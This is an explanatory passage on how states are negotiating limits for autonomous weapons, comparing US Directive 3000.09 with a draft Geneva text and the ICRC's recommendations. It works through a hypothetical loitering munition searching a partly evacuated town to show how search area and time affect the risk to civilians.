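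The group's 2023 report, which governments adopted by consensus, had already listed measures that states should take when necessary. Each measure concerns a different part of what a commander knows.

| Measure | How it helps the commander | What the commander still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | Narrows the list of things the weapon may attack | What else in the area looks like them |
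| Limit the duration | Keeps the commander's information fresher | How fast the area changes |
| Limit the area | Leaves a smaller place to study before launch | Who lives, works or shelters there |
| Limit the scale of the operation | Caps the damage if a judgement is wrong | Whether several weapons could make the same mistake |
| Train and instruct operators | Teaches them what the weapon can and cannot recognise | Whether today's conditions match the training |

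The limit on scale guards against many munitions making the same error, and it has no direct counterpart in the American rule on time and area. A commander who launches one munition that misidentifies a water tanker as a fuel lorry may learn of the error before sending another, but if 30 munitions search the town at once, all of them may have attacked water tankers before anyone finds out.

A commander can set these measures in advance, so they can work without a radio link. They make the commander's forecast easier, but don't help when a munition meets something the commander did not foresee. One of the main questions the wording leaves open is whether "control" requires a link for such cases.

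### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's review conference in November 2026 extended the work to 2028 without deciding whether the result would be a binding treaty, a political declaration or something else. The experts had already been working on the understanding that their draft would leave its legal status open, which let opponents of a treaty help write the text.

The United States and Russia, both reluctant to agree new rules, have long argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Its basic duties do apply, since attacking civilians is unlawful with any weapon. But existing law does not specify how long a machine may search after a person last saw the area, or whether the person must be able to stop it. Deveraux, who favours using these weapons, says there is no international consensus on what must happen before someone activates one.

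More than 120 countries have supported a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants one too, and since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For the rest, it recommends limits on targets, duration, area, scale and the situations in which armies use them, such as allowing them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It also wants people to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene in time.

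The ICRC's suggestions are clearer than the compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the convention works by consensus, so any participating government can block a text it dislikes. This favours wording that both sides can accept because they interpret it differently. An American official could read the phrase as a description of Directive 3000.09, while a treaty supporter could read it as a ban on drones that search for targets without a link to an operator.

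Supporters could get much stricter rules by negotiating a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia never joined either of those treaties and would probably stay out of this one too. A strict treaty without them might still affect which weapons other countries buy and how they fight alongside American forces. If the two countries joined a vaguer treaty, other governments might at least have a basis for asking them how they had judged the context of a particular attack.

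### One munition over a town

Suppose an American battalion is under fire from a lorry-mounted rocket launcher that hides in a nearby town between salvos. About half the residents have left. The battalion has a loitering munition that can search for 40 minutes, recognise launchers with its camera and attack without human approval. Enemy jamming will probably cut the radio link soon after launch.

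Under Directive 3000.09, the munition is an autonomous weapon used in attack, so none of the four exemptions applies and it needs both senior approvals or a waiver. If the officials approved it for use in open country, the town may count as a substantially different environment and require another review. Once it is approved, the battalion commander has to judge whether the attack is lawful and sensible and set limits that match the purpose, but nobody has to see the launcher before the munition dives at it.

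The settings for search area and time could greatly affect the risk to residents. Suppose that 12 lorries resembling launchers pass through each square kilometre of the town every hour, that the software mistakes 2 per cent of them for launchers, and that its errors are independent. A munition that searches two square kilometres for 40 minutes will encounter 16 of these lorries and have a 28 per cent chance of mistaking at least one for a launcher. A munition that searches half a square kilometre for 10 minutes will encounter one lorry and have a 2 per cent chance of mistaking it for a launcher.

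Either setting could satisfy the directive's clause on time and area, because either could match what the commander intended. Under the law of war, the commander would have a strong reason to choose the smaller search if it had a reasonable chance of finding the launcher. The battalion might first use radar to trace the rockets to a street. This would give the commander a better idea of where the launcher was, but not of who was standing beside it.

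Under the Geneva draft, the presence of residents means an attack in the town would need tighter limits on the target, time, area and number of munitions than one in open country. Beyond those limits, the answer depends on how governments interpret "control".

| Question | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva draft |
|---|---|---|
| When must a person judge? | At least before launch | Before launch; possibly during the search as well |
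| What must the commander know about the town? | Enough to use appropriate care and obey the law of war | Enough to obey the law and decide how much control the town requires |
| Must an operator see the launcher before the strike? | No | Not settled |
| May the munition attack after losing its link? | Yes, within its limits of time and area | Not settled; a strict reading of "control" would make it break off |

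The ICRC's suggested limit on situations of use would rule out using this munition while residents remained. That would protect them from its errors, but the battalion might use artillery instead, which could also kill people near the launcher. The commander could avoid this choice by using a munition that sends images to an operator and waits for approval, if the link worked despite the jamming. A relay drone flying high above the town might keep the link open long enough.

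If it did not, the commander could set the munition to attack only a lorry that it had just detected firing rockets. Delivery lorries don't fire rockets, so the software would need to recognise much less. But the battalion would have to endure another salvo first, and the munition would still have to detect anyone who ran into the street.
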